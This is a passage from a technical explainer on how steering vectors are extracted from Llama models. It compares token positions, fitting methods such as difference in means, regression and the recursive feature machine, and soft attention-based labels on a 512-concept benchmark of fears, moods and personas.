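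| Prefix in the comparison set | What remains | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | *r* + *f* + *o* + *l* | Plays a character who fears marriage |
| Personify someone | *f* + *o* + *l* | Fears marriage, with less play-acting |
| Personify someone who is afraid of snakes | (*o* − *o*′) + (*l* − *l*′) | Brings up marriage instead of snakes, with no general push towards fear |
| Personify someone who loves marriage | (*f* − *g*) + (*l* − *k*) | Sounds fearful instead of loving, with little push towards the topic of marriage |
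| Personify someone who is reading about marriage | *f* + *l* | Sounds fearful, and mentions marriage only as far as the link provides it |

The comparison with snakes cancels both role-play and fear, because both sets of prompts contain them. If the links are small, the result is little more than a vector for marriage minus a vector for snakes. Using many other fears instead of one would replace the snake terms with an average, so steering would no longer push specifically away from snakes. A researcher could do this with the existing benchmark by subtracting the average activation for all the fears from the average for the fear of marriage. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion in Claude.

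A vector like this might do well on the benchmark while containing almost no general fear. The test questions for fears, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?", already ask about fear, so steering the model towards marriage could be enough to make it answer "marriage". The same model might talk cheerfully about weddings if asked about its weekend. A good score therefore can't establish that the vector encodes a fear of marriage rather than just marriage.

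Comparing fear of marriage with love of marriage has the opposite problem, because it cancels the topic and leaves mostly the difference between fear and love. If the links were zero, this procedure would give the same vector for marriage, snakes and buttons, and would fail on the benchmark however accurately it captured fear. Comparing with a neutral mention of marriage also cancels the topic, but leaves fear itself rather than the difference between fear and love. The table assumes that reading about something adds little by itself and that the comparison prompts keep the role-play. If they contained only a factual sentence about marriage, *r* would also remain.

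A closer match between the two sets of prompts is therefore not always better. For steering, the most promising alternative is the bare instruction to personify someone, because it removes the role-play and keeps everything the answer needs. The instruction doesn't say whom to personify, so the model may supply a character of its own. A random assortment of unremarkable characters would avoid this but add some variety unrelated to the fear.

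A researcher who wants to know whether a fear of marriage has a component of its own needs to isolate *l*. This requires combining several of the comparisons in the table, because each one on its own leaves either the fear or the object in the result.

### Opposed instructions and selected answers

In *Persona vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead start with the name of a character trait and a plain-language description of it. An automated pipeline then writes prompts that elicit opposing behavior, for example evil and non-evil answers. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a propensity to hallucinate, and also experimented with politeness, apathy, humor and optimism.

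The opposed prompts deal with the role-play problem. If both sets tell the model how to behave, the effect of being instructed largely cancels, leaving the trait minus its opposite. *Concept definitions*, a web page that documents the data for another steering study, describes a similar design. For each of 20 concepts, GPT-5 starts from a human-written definition and writes five pairs of contrasting prompts, 100 questions for extracting the vector, and 100 for evaluating it.

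Chen and colleagues also check each answer for the trait, and only answers that exhibit it enter the positive set for a persona vector. This takes more work, because the model has to write the answers and someone or something has to judge them. In the fear recipe, the researcher reads the activation before the model has written anything, so nobody checks whether what it wrote about "Truth is objective" would have shown any fear of marriage.

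Selecting answers that show a trait also has a drawback, because those answers tend to share vocabulary, and part of the vector may reflect particular words rather than the disposition behind them. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that their vectors capture more than vocabulary. Adding the vectors changes how the model behaves, and shifts along them during further training correlate strongly with changes in personality. They say the mechanism is unclear, but they suspect that a persona persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts its expression in the near future.

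That explanation suits broad traits such as evil or humor, which can show up in almost any answer, but it applies less clearly to a fear of marriage. If a researcher used the 400 general statements, few answers might mention marriage, and the selection would leave little to average. Questions about weddings and spouses would produce more usable answers, but the opposing answers would also be about marriage, so the subtraction would cancel the topic that the benchmark tests for. The researcher could avoid this by letting the opposing character talk about something else, but the vector would then contain every other difference between the two conversations as well as the object. Chen and colleagues did not test fears of specific objects, and they leave open whether linear methods have more trouble with some personality traits than with others.

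## Choosing the token whose activation is read

A researcher could read the activation of any of the roughly 30 tokens in a prefixed prompt. Some researchers pool the activations of all the tokens. Most read only the last token or the one before it, and use the same position at every block and for every concept, as Beaglehole and colleagues did on the 512-concept benchmark. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the extraction with the same model and prompts but read a different token, and found that this choice largely determined which concepts they could steer.

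### The four tokens at the end of every prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text in which special tokens mark who is speaking. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a guide to the model's prompt format, describes a header before each message, made up of a marker that opens the header, the speaker's role, and a marker that closes it. The role can be system, user, assistant, or a fourth one for the output of tools. After the user's message, the prompt gives the assistant's header and stops, so the model continues with the assistant's reply. Every prompt on the benchmark therefore ends with the same four tokens:

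- the opening marker, named start_header_id
- the role word, "assistant"
- the closing marker, named end_header_id
- a newline

These tokens are the same in every prompt, so their activations can differ between prompts only because of the text before them. All four come after the prefix and can attend to it, but each has its own attention weights. At a given block, the opening marker might put 40% of its attention weight on the prefix while the newline puts 5%.

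Attention also runs only backwards, so the activation at the opening marker would be the same if the next word were "user" instead of "assistant". The three later activations can all reflect that the assistant is about to speak. The format almost completely determines what follows each of the first three tokens, and the model has to choose the first word of a reply only at the newline.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed how much activations at two nearby positions can differ. In three chat models, including Llama-3-8B, they compared the last token of the user's message with the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the message, harmful requests clustered together even when the model complied with them, whereas at the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused.

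They extracted one direction at the end of the message and another at the end of the prompt. To test them, they gave the model harmless requests and asked whether each request could cause harm. The model normally answered no. Steering along the direction from the end of the message changed the answer to yes, while steering along the direction from the end of the prompt tended to leave it at no. The two directions therefore represented different concepts, even though they were read only a few tokens apart.

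### Scores at each token

The table gives Davarmanesh and colleagues' steering scores for Llama-3.1-8B, using vectors they extracted with the recursive feature machine (RFM). The last row is for their method of choosing the token by its attention to the prefix.

| Token | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
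| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Beaglehole and colleagues read the activation at the closing marker, where moods score 89 points higher than fears. At the opening marker, two tokens earlier, fears score 2 points higher than moods. The score for fears drops from 74.5% at the opening marker to 9.3% at the next token, and the score for loved places drops in the same way.

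No single token works best for every class. The opening marker has the highest average of the four, so it would have been a better fixed choice overall than the closing marker. But switching to it would have lowered results by 16 points on personas, 18 on experts and 26 on moods.

Some of the published answers show how a vector read from an unsuitable token can lose part of a concept. A vector for "overjoyed" from the opening marker produced an answer about going to the beach, with a cool breeze and calm waves, which was pleasant rather than overjoyed. The vector from a token chosen by attention produced an answer in capital letters about flying to Bora Bora. A vector for a behavioral economist from the newline produced an answer that introduced the speaker as a cognitive psychologist, an expert in a neighbouring field. A vector for a fear of blood from the role word produced a worm-faced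 villain who feeds on screams, with no mention of blood. Davarmanesh and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common each kind of failure is.

### The same pattern with five extraction methods

The effect does not depend on the RFM. Davarmanesh and colleagues ran the comparison with four other ways of turning activations into a vector: difference in means, principal component analysis, linear regression and logistic regression.

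| Method | Fears, opening marker | Fears, closing marker | Moods, opening marker | Moods, closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Difference in means | 72.5% | 5.9% | 53.9% | 97.1% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.5% | 4.6% | 49.6% | 95.7% |
| Logistic regression | 59.8% | 8.3% | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear regression | 33.7% | 6.9% | 51.0% | 95.9% |

With every method, fears score higher at the opening marker and moods score higher at the closing marker. No method scores above 12.1% on fears at any of the three later tokens.

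At the opening marker, the order of difficulty clearly reverses with two of the methods. Fears lead moods by 19 points with difference in means and by 23 points with principal component analysis. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Each class has about 100 concepts with five questions each, and the standard error of the difference would be only about 7 points even if the five answers for a concept always succeeded or failed together. By the same estimate, the 2-point lead for fears with the RFM is effectively a tie. Moods stay ahead with the two regression methods, by 13 and 17 points.

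The comparison may be somewhat biased against moods, because Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same steering strengths that Beaglehole and colleagues had used with the closing marker. Vectors from the opening marker might need different strengths to produce a mood reliably.

### What this means for the claim about linear methods

Linear methods struggle to extract fears of specific objects when the activation is read at the closing marker, but mostly not when it is read at the opening marker. For these fears, the difference in means, one of the simplest linear methods, scores within 2 points of the nonlinear RFM at the opening marker and within 5 points at the closing marker. Both methods score more than 60 points higher at the opening marker than at the closing marker.

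Linear regression is an exception. It reaches only 33.7% even at the better token, though that is still five times its score at the closing marker. Plain subtraction works on the same activations, so a usable vector was available. Regression weights can make a poor vector to add, as in the example of "cat" and "happy".

The low scores at the closing marker also don't show that fears are more complex than other concepts. Difference in means at the opening marker scores 72.5% on fears, 72.3% on loved places, 53.9% on moods, 39.0% on personas and 9.2% on experts. Researchers who used only this combination might have reported that fears were easy to extract and expertise was hard, and tried to explain why language models don't represent expertise as a direction. How difficult a class appears depends on the combination of token and method, so a low score from one combination is weak evidence of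 how the model represents the concept.

The claim remains partly supported, because more than a quarter of the answers about fears still failed at the opening marker. These scores alone can't show whether the remaining failures come from the model or from other parts of the procedure.

### Choosing a token by its attention to the prefix

The best of the four tokens may differ between concepts in a class and between blocks, so running the benchmark with each token and keeping the best one for each class may not find it. With four tokens and 32 blocks, each concept has 4³² combinations, or about 18 quintillion, which is too many to test by steering the model and judging its answers.

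Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose the token that attends most to the prefix. At a given block, let *A*ₜⱼ(*p*) be the attention weight that token *t* gives to token *j* in prompt *p*, and let the prefix occupy tokens 1 to *m*. The chosen token is

*t*\* = argmaxₜ maxₚ [ *A*ₜ₁(*p*) + *A*ₜ₂(*p*) + … + *A*ₜₘ(*p*) ],

where *t* ranges over the four final tokens, *p* ranges over the 200 prefixed prompts, and argmaxₜ means the token for which the expression is largest. The sum in brackets is the share of its attention that the token gives to the prefix in one prompt. The rule finds each token's highest share in any prompt and picks the token with the highest result, separately at each block. The model computes the attention weights anyway when it processes the prompts, so the rule needs no steered answers and no judge.

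Choosing the token this way raised the RFM's average score from 49.3% at the closing marker to 78.2%. The other four methods also improved, with gains ranging from 11 points for linear regression to 33 for principal component analysis. Difference in means reached 74.4%, well above the RFM's score at the closing marker. These gains did not come from changing the labels, because every prefixed prompt still counted as a full example of the concept.

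The rule generally picks the tokens that score best in the fixed-token comparison. For fears it most often picks the opening marker, and for moods the closing marker or the newline. Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving each class a suitable token. Using the best fixed token for each class would average 73.5% with the RFM, but a researcher would have to run the benchmark first to identify those tokens. The rule does 5 points better without using any benchmark scores. Nearly all of that gain comes from the experts class, where the rule scores 78.6% against 54.7% for the best fixed token. For fears, the rule does slightly worse than always using the opening marker.

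Expert concepts may benefit because the rule can use different tokens at different blocks. In plots for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the rule used the newline for Aristotle at block 18 but the closing marker at blocks 17 and 36. For love of Milan, it used the opening marker at all three blocks.

Choosing the token by its highest share in any prompt lets one prompt out of 200 decide the choice. Suppose the opening marker gives the prefix 10%, 45% and 12% of its attention in three prompts, while the closing marker gives it 30%, 32% and 28%. The opening marker has the highest single share, but the closing marker has the higher average, 30% against 22%. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried the average, which did worse overall with all five methods. Switching to the average hardly affected fears, but it lowered the score for loved places with difference in means from 77.3% to 42.9%. Perhaps the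 prefix matters only for certain statements, so averaging over all of them hides the token that responds to it in those cases. Personas fit this explanation less well, since the average raised their score with the RFM from 62.7% to 68.3%.

Choosing the token by attention should also carry over to other models more easily than reading the opening marker. The number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extracting a vector (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

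### Choosing the token whose activation changes most

An alternative is to pick the token whose activation changes most when the prefix is added to the prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tested this, measuring the change as the length of the difference between the two activations. Choosing by attention gave the greater improvement, perhaps because activations also change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

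The earlier division of the contrast into role-play, fear, object and link shows how this could happen. In an example that leaves out fear and the link, role-play and the object move the activation in perpendicular directions, by 10 and 1 respectively at one token and by 3 each at another. The total changes are about 10.0 and 4.2, so the alternative rule picks the first token. But when each change is scaled to length 1, the object's component is only 0.10 at the first token, compared with 0.71 at the second.

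Attention avoids part of this problem, because each token's weights sum to 1 however large its activations are. But the formula adds up attention to the whole prefix, so a token that attends to "Personify someone" counts as much as one that attends to "marriage". A stricter rule for fears would count only the weights on the object. Attention weights also miss indirect routes. The closing marker could attend very little to the prefix and still receive information about it from the opening marker, which had attended to the prefix at an earlier block.

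### Why neighbouring tokens might differ

The experiments show which token works for each of the four classes but not why, and Davarmanesh and colleagues offer no explanation. The following possibilities are conjectures, and more than one may be true.

One explanation is that the last tokens mainly prepare the reply. If moods affect more replies than object-directed fears do, a mood is more likely than the object of a fear to still be represented at the newline. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar in Claude, using eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. The emotion vectors' activity at the end of the user's message barely correlated with their activity at the colon just before the reply (*r* = 0.11). The "loving" vector's activity rose between the two positions in all eight prompts, whatever the user felt.

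This explanation doesn't easily account for personas and experts, which also score best at the closing marker with the RFM. Ada Lovelace is as specific a concept as marriage, so the closing marker can't hold only tone. Perhaps it also holds the speaker's identity because that affects every reply, whereas a feared object or a loved city matters only when the conversation is about it.

The opening marker may also store the content of the user's message for use at later tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions, taken from the end of the user's message, varied with the category of risk, while refusal directions, taken from the end of the prompt, were more alike across categories. If the same pattern holds for fears, the vectors for different fears should be more alike at the closing marker than at the opening marker. A researcher could check this by computing cosine similarities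 between existing vectors.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that template tokens help store and route the prompt's meaning in image generators. For the prompt "An apple", the image positions in Qwen-Image gave 23% of their attention to template tokens and 2% to the words of the prompt. This is a looser parallel because Llama is a different kind of model, so it shows only that formatting tokens can take on such a role.

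The word "assistant" might cause the sudden drop by activating the helpful character that the model plays by default, which would compete with the character in the prefix. The opening marker would not be affected because it comes before the role word. This would explain why fears, loved places, personas and experts all score much lower at the role word than one token earlier, but not why personas then recover from 24.7% to 62.5% at the closing marker. Replacing "assistant" with another role would test this, since it would change the activations at the three tokens after the opening marker but not at the opening marker itself.

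Finally, the activation at the closing marker may encode the object of the fear in a form that a classifier could detect but that doesn't work for steering. Davarmanesh and colleagues add each vector at every token position, so a vector has to work at positions other than the one it came from. They measured only the steered answers. A classifier trained to distinguish a fear of marriage from a fear of snakes at the closing marker would show whether information about the object is still there.

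## Fitting the direction and labelling the examples

Once the researcher has chosen a token at each block, each concept has 400 training activations per block, half from prompts with the prefix and half from prompts without it. A fitting method turns these into a single vector. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared five methods, which differ mainly in how they treat a prefix that affects some prompts more than others.

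In the formulas below, *h*ᵢ is the activation for prompt *i* and *y*ᵢ is its label. The labels are usually hard, meaning that *y*ᵢ is 1 for every prompt with the prefix and 0 for every other prompt. In the last step of all five methods, the researcher scales the vector to length 1, then reverses it if the activations' projections onto it correlate negatively with the labels, so that a positive steering strength strengthens the concept.

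### Difference in means and principal components

The difference in means is

*v* = (average of *h*ᵢ over prompts with the prefix) − (average of *h*ᵢ over prompts without it).

It has no settings to tune. Principal component analysis starts by pairing each activation from a prefixed prompt with a randomly chosen one from the other set and subtracting, which gives differences *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ. The concept vector is the unit vector *v* that makes

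(*v · d*₁)² + (*v · d*₂)² + … + (*v · d*ₙ)²

as large as possible. Beaglehole and colleagues also reverse each difference at random, for the same reason that Zou and colleagues shuffled their pairs.

These two methods are closely related. The average of the differences is the difference in means, *d̄*, and the average of (*v · d*ᵢ)² equals (*v · d̄*)² plus the variance of *v · d*ᵢ. If the average difference is large compared with the scatter around it, the first term dominates and both methods return nearly the same vector. On fears in Llama-3.1-8B, with the token chosen by its attention to the prefix, difference in means scored 75.6% and principal component analysis scored 75.0%.

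### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression looks for weights *w* that predict the labels. It minimises

(*w · h*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*w · h*ₙ − *y*ₙ)² + λ‖*w*‖²,

where the last term penalises large weights and λ sets the size of the penalty. Logistic regression converts *w · h* into a probability that the prompt has the prefix,

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w · h*)),

and chooses the weights that make the actual labels most probable, again with a penalty. In both cases the scaled weights serve as the concept vector. Beaglehole and colleagues left out the constant *b* that a linear classifier normally has, because including it gave vectors that steered less well. They added it back when they only wanted to detect a concept.

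The penalty is needed because each activation contains several thousand numbers and there are only 400 examples. Many different sets of weights can predict every label perfectly, and the penalty favours the one with the smallest weights.

Regression also differs from difference in means in how it treats variation within each set of prompts. If the components of the activations are uncorrelated, linear regression without a penalty divides each component of the difference in means by that component's variance within the sets. Suppose the prefix moves the average activation by 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, but the activations have a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Difference in means weights the two directions equally, whereas regression gives the first a ninth of the weight of the second. This is sensible for classification, because a component that varies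 a lot is a less reliable sign of the prefix, but for steering it may give little weight to the component that produces the concept.

This may be why regression did worse than plain subtraction on fears. With the same tokens and hard labels, subtraction scored 75.6%, logistic regression 62.4% and linear regression 34.1%.

No method is best for every concept. The order was different when Beaglehole and colleagues steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. The two regressions and the RFM beat difference in means and principal component analysis, and principal component analysis produced no valid translations. On translation between human languages, all five methods had similar ratings.

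Another of their examples resembles a fear vector that captures fear but not its object. They steered Llama-3.1-8B to take "Newton" to mean the American football player Cam Newton, even when the question suggested Isaac. With the vector from principal component analysis, the model described Newton as a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers. With the vector from linear regression, it said he invented the first baseball. Both vectors moved the answer towards American sport but not to the right person. The RFM vector produced an accurate summary of the quarterback's career.

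### The recursive feature machine

The RFM alternates between fitting a nonlinear predictor and finding which directions in activation space the predictor relies on. A matrix *M* determines how it measures the distance between activations. *M* starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.

The first step fits the predictor. The similarity of two activations *x* and *z* is

*K*(*x*, *z*) = exp(−√((*x* − *z*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *z*)) / *L*),

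which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number *L* controls how fast it falls. The prediction for a new activation *h* is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training activations,

*f*(*h*) = α₁*K*(*h*₁, *h*) + … + αₙ*K*(*h*ₙ, *h*).

A method called kernel ridge regression finds the coefficients αᵢ that fit the labels, with a penalty much like the one in linear regression.

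The second step updates *M*. At each training activation, the gradient ∇*f* points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a square matrix, and the new *M* is the average of these matrices:

*M* = (1/*n*) [∇*f*(*h*₁)∇*f*(*h*₁)ᵀ + … + ∇*f*(*h*ₙ)∇*f*(*h*ₙ)ᵀ].

This is the average gradient outer product. The algorithm then returns to the first step with the new *M*, which stretches distances along directions that affected the predictions and shrinks them along directions that did not. For example, suppose *M* is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, and *L* is 1. Two activations one unit apart along the first axis now have a distance of 2 and a similarity of 0.14. Along the second axis, the same separation gives a distance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.61. Under the original *M*, both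 similarities would have been 0.37. Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds at each block.

The final *M* contains information about many directions, but for steering the researcher keeps only its top eigenvector, the unit vector *v* along which the squared slope (*v* · ∇*f*)² is largest on average. Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) at half of the training activations and (0, 1) at the other half. Then *M* has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, the top eigenvector is (1, 0), and the steering vector has no component in the second direction, although the predictor used it. To detect a concept rather than produce it, Beaglehole and colleagues often kept two or three eigenvectors per block.

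If the predictor were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and the top eigenvector would be its weights. The RFM has an advantage when the relationship is curved. For example, if the label is high at both ends of an axis and low in the middle, linear regression finds no overall slope, but the RFM still identifies the axis because the slopes are steep on both sides. Steering adds the same multiple of *v* to every activation even when the relationship is curved, so a high steering score with the RFM is still evidence that a single direction can produce the concept.

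### Why a prefix has uneven effects

Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that fears were difficult to extract partly because hard labels give every prefixed prompt a 1, although a prefix about snakes affects the answer to a question about fears far more than the answer to one about the sky. They add that this difference is clearer in current models if the prompt also asks for a direct answer, presumably because a model that can elaborate may mention snakes in a reply about the sky.

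The training prompts on the benchmark ask for thoughts on general statements, so the differences are probably subtler. "Money can't buy happiness" seems more likely to evoke a fear of marriage than "Truth is objective". To check for such differences, Davarmanesh and colleagues plotted the activations of the same prompts with and without the prefix, and coloured the prefixed ones by the token's attention to the prefix. Attention was far higher for some prompts than for others.

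Moods could also be easier to extract because they affect replies more evenly than fears do. Every prefixed prompt is labelled 1, which is about right if a mood affects almost any reply, but wrong for most prompts if a fear affects only a few replies.

### Soft labels

Soft labels replace the 1 with the share of the chosen token's attention that goes to the prefix, so a share of 45% gives a label of 0.45. The rule for choosing tokens uses the same sum. Prompts without the prefix keep a label of 0. The same prompt can have a high label at one block and a low one at the next.

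Beaglehole and colleagues had already fitted the RFM to graded labels, using it to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from a model's activations. The resulting vector could steer the model's own reviews of ordinary items to moderately positive or negative ratings as well as extreme ones. But a star rating is a person's direct report of how positive the review is, whereas attention to the prefix is only a proxy for how active the concept is.

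A small example shows what difference the labels can make. In this example, activations have two coordinates, the first for the concept and the second for the presence of a prefix. Four prompts with the prefix have activations (1.2, 1), (1.0, 1), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, 1), so the prefix activates the concept strongly in two of them and barely in the others. In these four prompts, the token's attention to the prefix is 0.6, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, respectively. Four prompts without the prefix all have activations (0, 0). The regressions in the table have no penalty.

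| Method | Labels | Direction, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Hard | (0.51, 0.86) |
| Principal components | Hard | (0.59, 0.81) |
| Linear regression | Hard | (0, 1) |
| Linear regression | Soft | (1, 0) |

Subtracting the averages gives (0.6, 1), a mixture of the concept and the prefix, which is scaled to give the vector in the first row. Principal component analysis gives a similar mixture. Hard-label regression gives the concept no weight, because the weights (0, 1) predict all eight labels exactly. The concept coordinate can't predict them exactly because it varies among the prefixed prompts, which all have the same label. With soft labels, the weights (0.5, 0) fit exactly, so regression returns the concept axis. Steering at strength 0.6 would move an activation 0.6 towards the concept with this direction, compared with 0.31 for difference in means and 0 for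 hard-label regression.

Soft labels work here because they let regression compare prefixed prompts with one another. Giving the strongly affected prompts more weight would not be enough, because the attention-weighted average of the prefixed activations would be about (1.0, 1), which has more of the concept than before but just as much of the prefix. Davarmanesh and colleagues note that neither difference in means nor principal component analysis can readily use soft labels without modification.

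In the example, attention is exactly proportional to the concept, but in practice a token may attend to the prefix for other reasons. If the two weakly affected prompts had attention of 0.2 instead of 0.05, soft-label regression would return (0.91, 0.42), a vector that again includes some of the prefix's effect. Because the label counts attention to the whole prefix, a statement that leads the model to play its character more vividly could also have a high label, even if the character's fear of marriage never becomes relevant. Soft labels can help remove whatever is constant across the prefixed prompts, such as the shift in token positions, but not role-play that varies with the fear.

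Soft labels correct for uneven effects only during extraction. Steering still adds the same vector whether the question is about the sky or about fear. Patringenaru writes that the next steps in the 512-concept benchmark research include adapting the method to specific inputs.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Davarmanesh and colleagues tested soft labels with the RFM and with linear regression, using attention to choose the token in every case. They say logistic regression could also use soft labels, but they did not report results for it.

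| Class | RFM, hard | RFM, soft | Linear regression, hard | Linear regression, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 91.5% | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Loved places | 77.9% | 95.6% | 31.0% | 84.2% |
| Personas | 62.7% | 93.6% | 39.6% | 80.0% |
| Experts | 78.6% | 96.5% | 52.7% | 81.2% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Average | 78.2% | 94.8% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

With soft labels and the RFM, fears score only 5 points below moods. With the same method but hard labels at the closing marker, they scored 89 points below. A single vector per block can therefore produce nearly all of these fears in this model, at least by the benchmark's standard.

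In some published answers, the model keeps more closely to the feared object when steered with a soft-label vector than with a hard-label one. One prompt asked what form a fear would take if it visited in the night. Steered towards a fear of mushrooms, the model described a slithery snake with glowing eyes with the hard-label vector, but a little mushroom with a wavy cap with the soft-label vector, and shuddered at the thought. For a fear of bathing, the hard-label answer was about getting stuck in a small space, and the soft-label answer was about an accident in a public shower. Davarmanesh and colleagues selected these pairs to show the improvement.

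Part of linear regression's rise on fears came from its unusually poor result with hard labels. With soft labels it reached 76.2%, about the same as the 75.6% that difference in means reached with hard labels. This fits the worked example, in which hard-label regression discards the concept and difference in means keeps part of it. On personas and experts, however, soft-label regression beat difference in means by about 20 points each, so soft labels must have done more than correct a weakness of regression.

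The best evidence that soft labels help with fears is that the RFM reached 91.5% with them, while no method with hard labels exceeded 76% at either the attention-chosen tokens or any fixed one. It is unclear why the RFM gained more from soft labels than linear regression did. Attention weights can't exceed 1, so doubling the concept's component in an activation doesn't necessarily double the label. A nonlinear predictor could fit that relationship better, which may explain the difference.

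The first comparison gave soft labels an advantage, because Davarmanesh and colleagues tried ten steering strengths with soft labels but only six with hard ones, and counted the best answer to each question. When they repeated the hard-label test with all ten strengths, fears scored 76%, still well short of the 92% for soft labels. The hard-label score for loved places fell from 78% to 73%. Trying more strengths can't lower a score based on the best answers unless the original answers or judgements change, so some of them must have changed between runs. Differences of about 5 points in these tables may therefore be due to chance.

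Scores for moods barely changed with either method. This is consistent with the explanation based on uneven effects but isn't evidence for it, because moods already scored above 96% and had almost no room to improve. Fears didn't improve unusually much either. With the RFM, fears, loved places and experts each gained 18 or 19 points, and personas gained 31.

These results also leave open whether attention helps because it tracks the concept. One test would be to shuffle the soft labels among the prefixed prompts for a concept, which would keep the same numbers but break the link between each number and its prompt. If attention helps because it tracks the concept, the gains should largely disappear. Another test would be to let the model answer each training prompt, have a judge grade how much fear of marriage the answer shows, and use those grades as labels. If attention is a good proxy,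 the two sets of labels should agree.

### Larger models and more data

Soft labels were less reliable on two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested each model with the original 400 statements and with 1,200, using the RFM.

| Model and class | 400 statements, hard | 400, soft | 1,200, hard | 1,200, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, fears | 56.6% | 51.7% | 55.4% | 66.9% |
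| Llama-3.1-70B, loved places | 88.8% | 81.7% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, moods | 91.8% | 82.9% | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, all classes | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fears | 60.6% | 70.5% | 57.2% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, loved places | 89.4% | 93.7% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, moods | 81.2% | 92.2% | 74.1% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, all classes | 74.7% | 83.0% | 72.1% | 85.9% |

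On Llama-3.1-70B with the original data, soft labels lowered the score for all five classes, and the average fell by more than 10 points. This happened even though Davarmanesh and colleagues again tried more steering strengths with soft labels than with hard ones. Tripling the data raised the soft-label average to 84.3%, about the same as with hard labels. With the larger dataset, soft labels scored 11 points higher than hard labels on fears but 11 points lower on personas (82.5% compared with 93.2%). On Llama-3.3-70B, a model of the same size, soft labels improved every class even with the original data. Davarmanesh and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ.

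Moods on Llama-3.3-70B allow a test that the smaller model did not, because they scored 81.2% with hard labels and so had room to improve. Soft labels raised that score by 11 points, slightly more than the 10-point gain for fears. If soft labels help by correcting for uneven prefixes, the prefixes for moods must also have been uneven in this model, and unevenness can't be what separates moods from fears. Alternatively, soft labels may have helped for some other reason.

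Davarmanesh and colleagues say that tripling the data makes hard labels perform worse and soft labels perform better, which they take as support for their account that hard labels fail to capture how active the concept is. Soft labels did improve on average on both models. With hard labels, the average fell by 2.6 points on Llama-3.3-70B but rose by 0.4 on Llama-3.1-70B, and both changes are small enough to be chance. Their account does not really require hard labels to get worse, either. In the worked example, hard-label regression returns the prefix axis however many prompts it has, so extra data would leave it equally wrong.

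More data may help soft labels because most of the information comes from a few prompts. If only a quarter of the statements bring out a fear, 200 prefixed prompts contain 50 useful ones, and 600 contain 150. But Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the preprocessing in this experiment, scaling the activations to the same length and rescaling the soft labels to a standard range. Their description does not make clear whether they did the same for the smaller data set. If they did not, the preprocessing could account for part of the gain. In the variant of the worked example where the weakest attention was 0.2, rescaling the prefixed prompts' labels to run from 0 to 1 would by itself bring the fitted direction back to (0.99, −0.10), almost exactly the concept axis.

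Fears had the lowest score of the five classes in seven of the eight combinations of model, labels and data size. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B with soft labels and 1,200 statements, where experts scored 77.5% and fears 80.2%. The gap nearly closed in the 8-billion-parameter model but remained in the larger ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, a third of the answers about fears failed even under the best conditions.

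Loved places, however, scored between 82% and 95% on the larger models, and on Llama-3.3-70B they beat moods in all four columns. On the smaller model, fears and loved places had both failed at the closing marker, which suggested that having an object caused the difficulty. On the larger models, the difficulty seems specific to fears or to the questions used to test them. One hard-label answer from Llama-3.3-70B is some evidence that the questions are the problem. When steered towards a fear of becoming ugly and asked for the scariest thing in the world, the model answered "Being trapped in a mirror, forever." That might well frighten someone with this fear, but it doesn't mention ugliness.

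## Choosing where and how strongly to steer, and predicting failure

Extraction gives the researcher one vector per block. The researcher must then choose which blocks to steer and how strongly. A bad choice of either can make a usable vector seem not to work.

### Scoring each block

Researchers have mostly chosen blocks by hand. Zou and colleagues steered blocks 8 to 32 of one Llama 2 model, and Beaglehole and colleagues steered every block except the first. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead calculated a concept enrichment score for each block, which measures how consistently the token chosen at that block attends to the prefix.

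The score comes from a permutation test. A block's attention layer contains many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights, and the test treats every head separately. For one head and one prefixed prompt, the steps are:

1. Add up the weight that the chosen token gives to the prefix.
2. Shuffle the token's weights at random among the positions before it, and add up the weight that now falls on the prefix. Do this 500 times.
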